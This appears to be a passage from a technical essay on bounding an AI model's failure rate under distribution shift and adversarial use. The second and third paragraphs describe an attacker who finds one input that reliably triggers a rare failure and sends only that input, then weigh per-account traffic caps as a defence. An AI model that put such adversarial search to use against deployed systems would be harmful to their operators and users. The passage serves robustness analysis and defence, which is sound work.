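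People also change what they do in response to a model. If an assistant handles routine questions well, its users may start to bring it harder ones. That shifts probability toward the cases where the model is weak, as the worst case assumes. Earlier shifts need not have gone in this direction, because earlier users had not yet learned what the model could do.

An attacker who searches for failures and finds one input that always causes a one-in-a-million failure can send only that input, so all of their requests fail. To cover a target made up only of such requests, a KL ball would need a radius of at least 13.8 nats, and Γ would have to be at least a million. If such attackers send a share a of all requests, the overall failure rate is at least a, however rare the failure was in testing. Past shifts can't be used to estimate a unless the same attackers were already present.

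Against an attacker, a limit that the operator enforces is better than one estimated from history. For example, the operator can cap each account's share of the traffic at 0.01%, so an attacker with one account adds at most 100 failures per million requests. That is still 100 times the original rate of one per million, and the cap doesn't stop an attacker who opens a thousand accounts.
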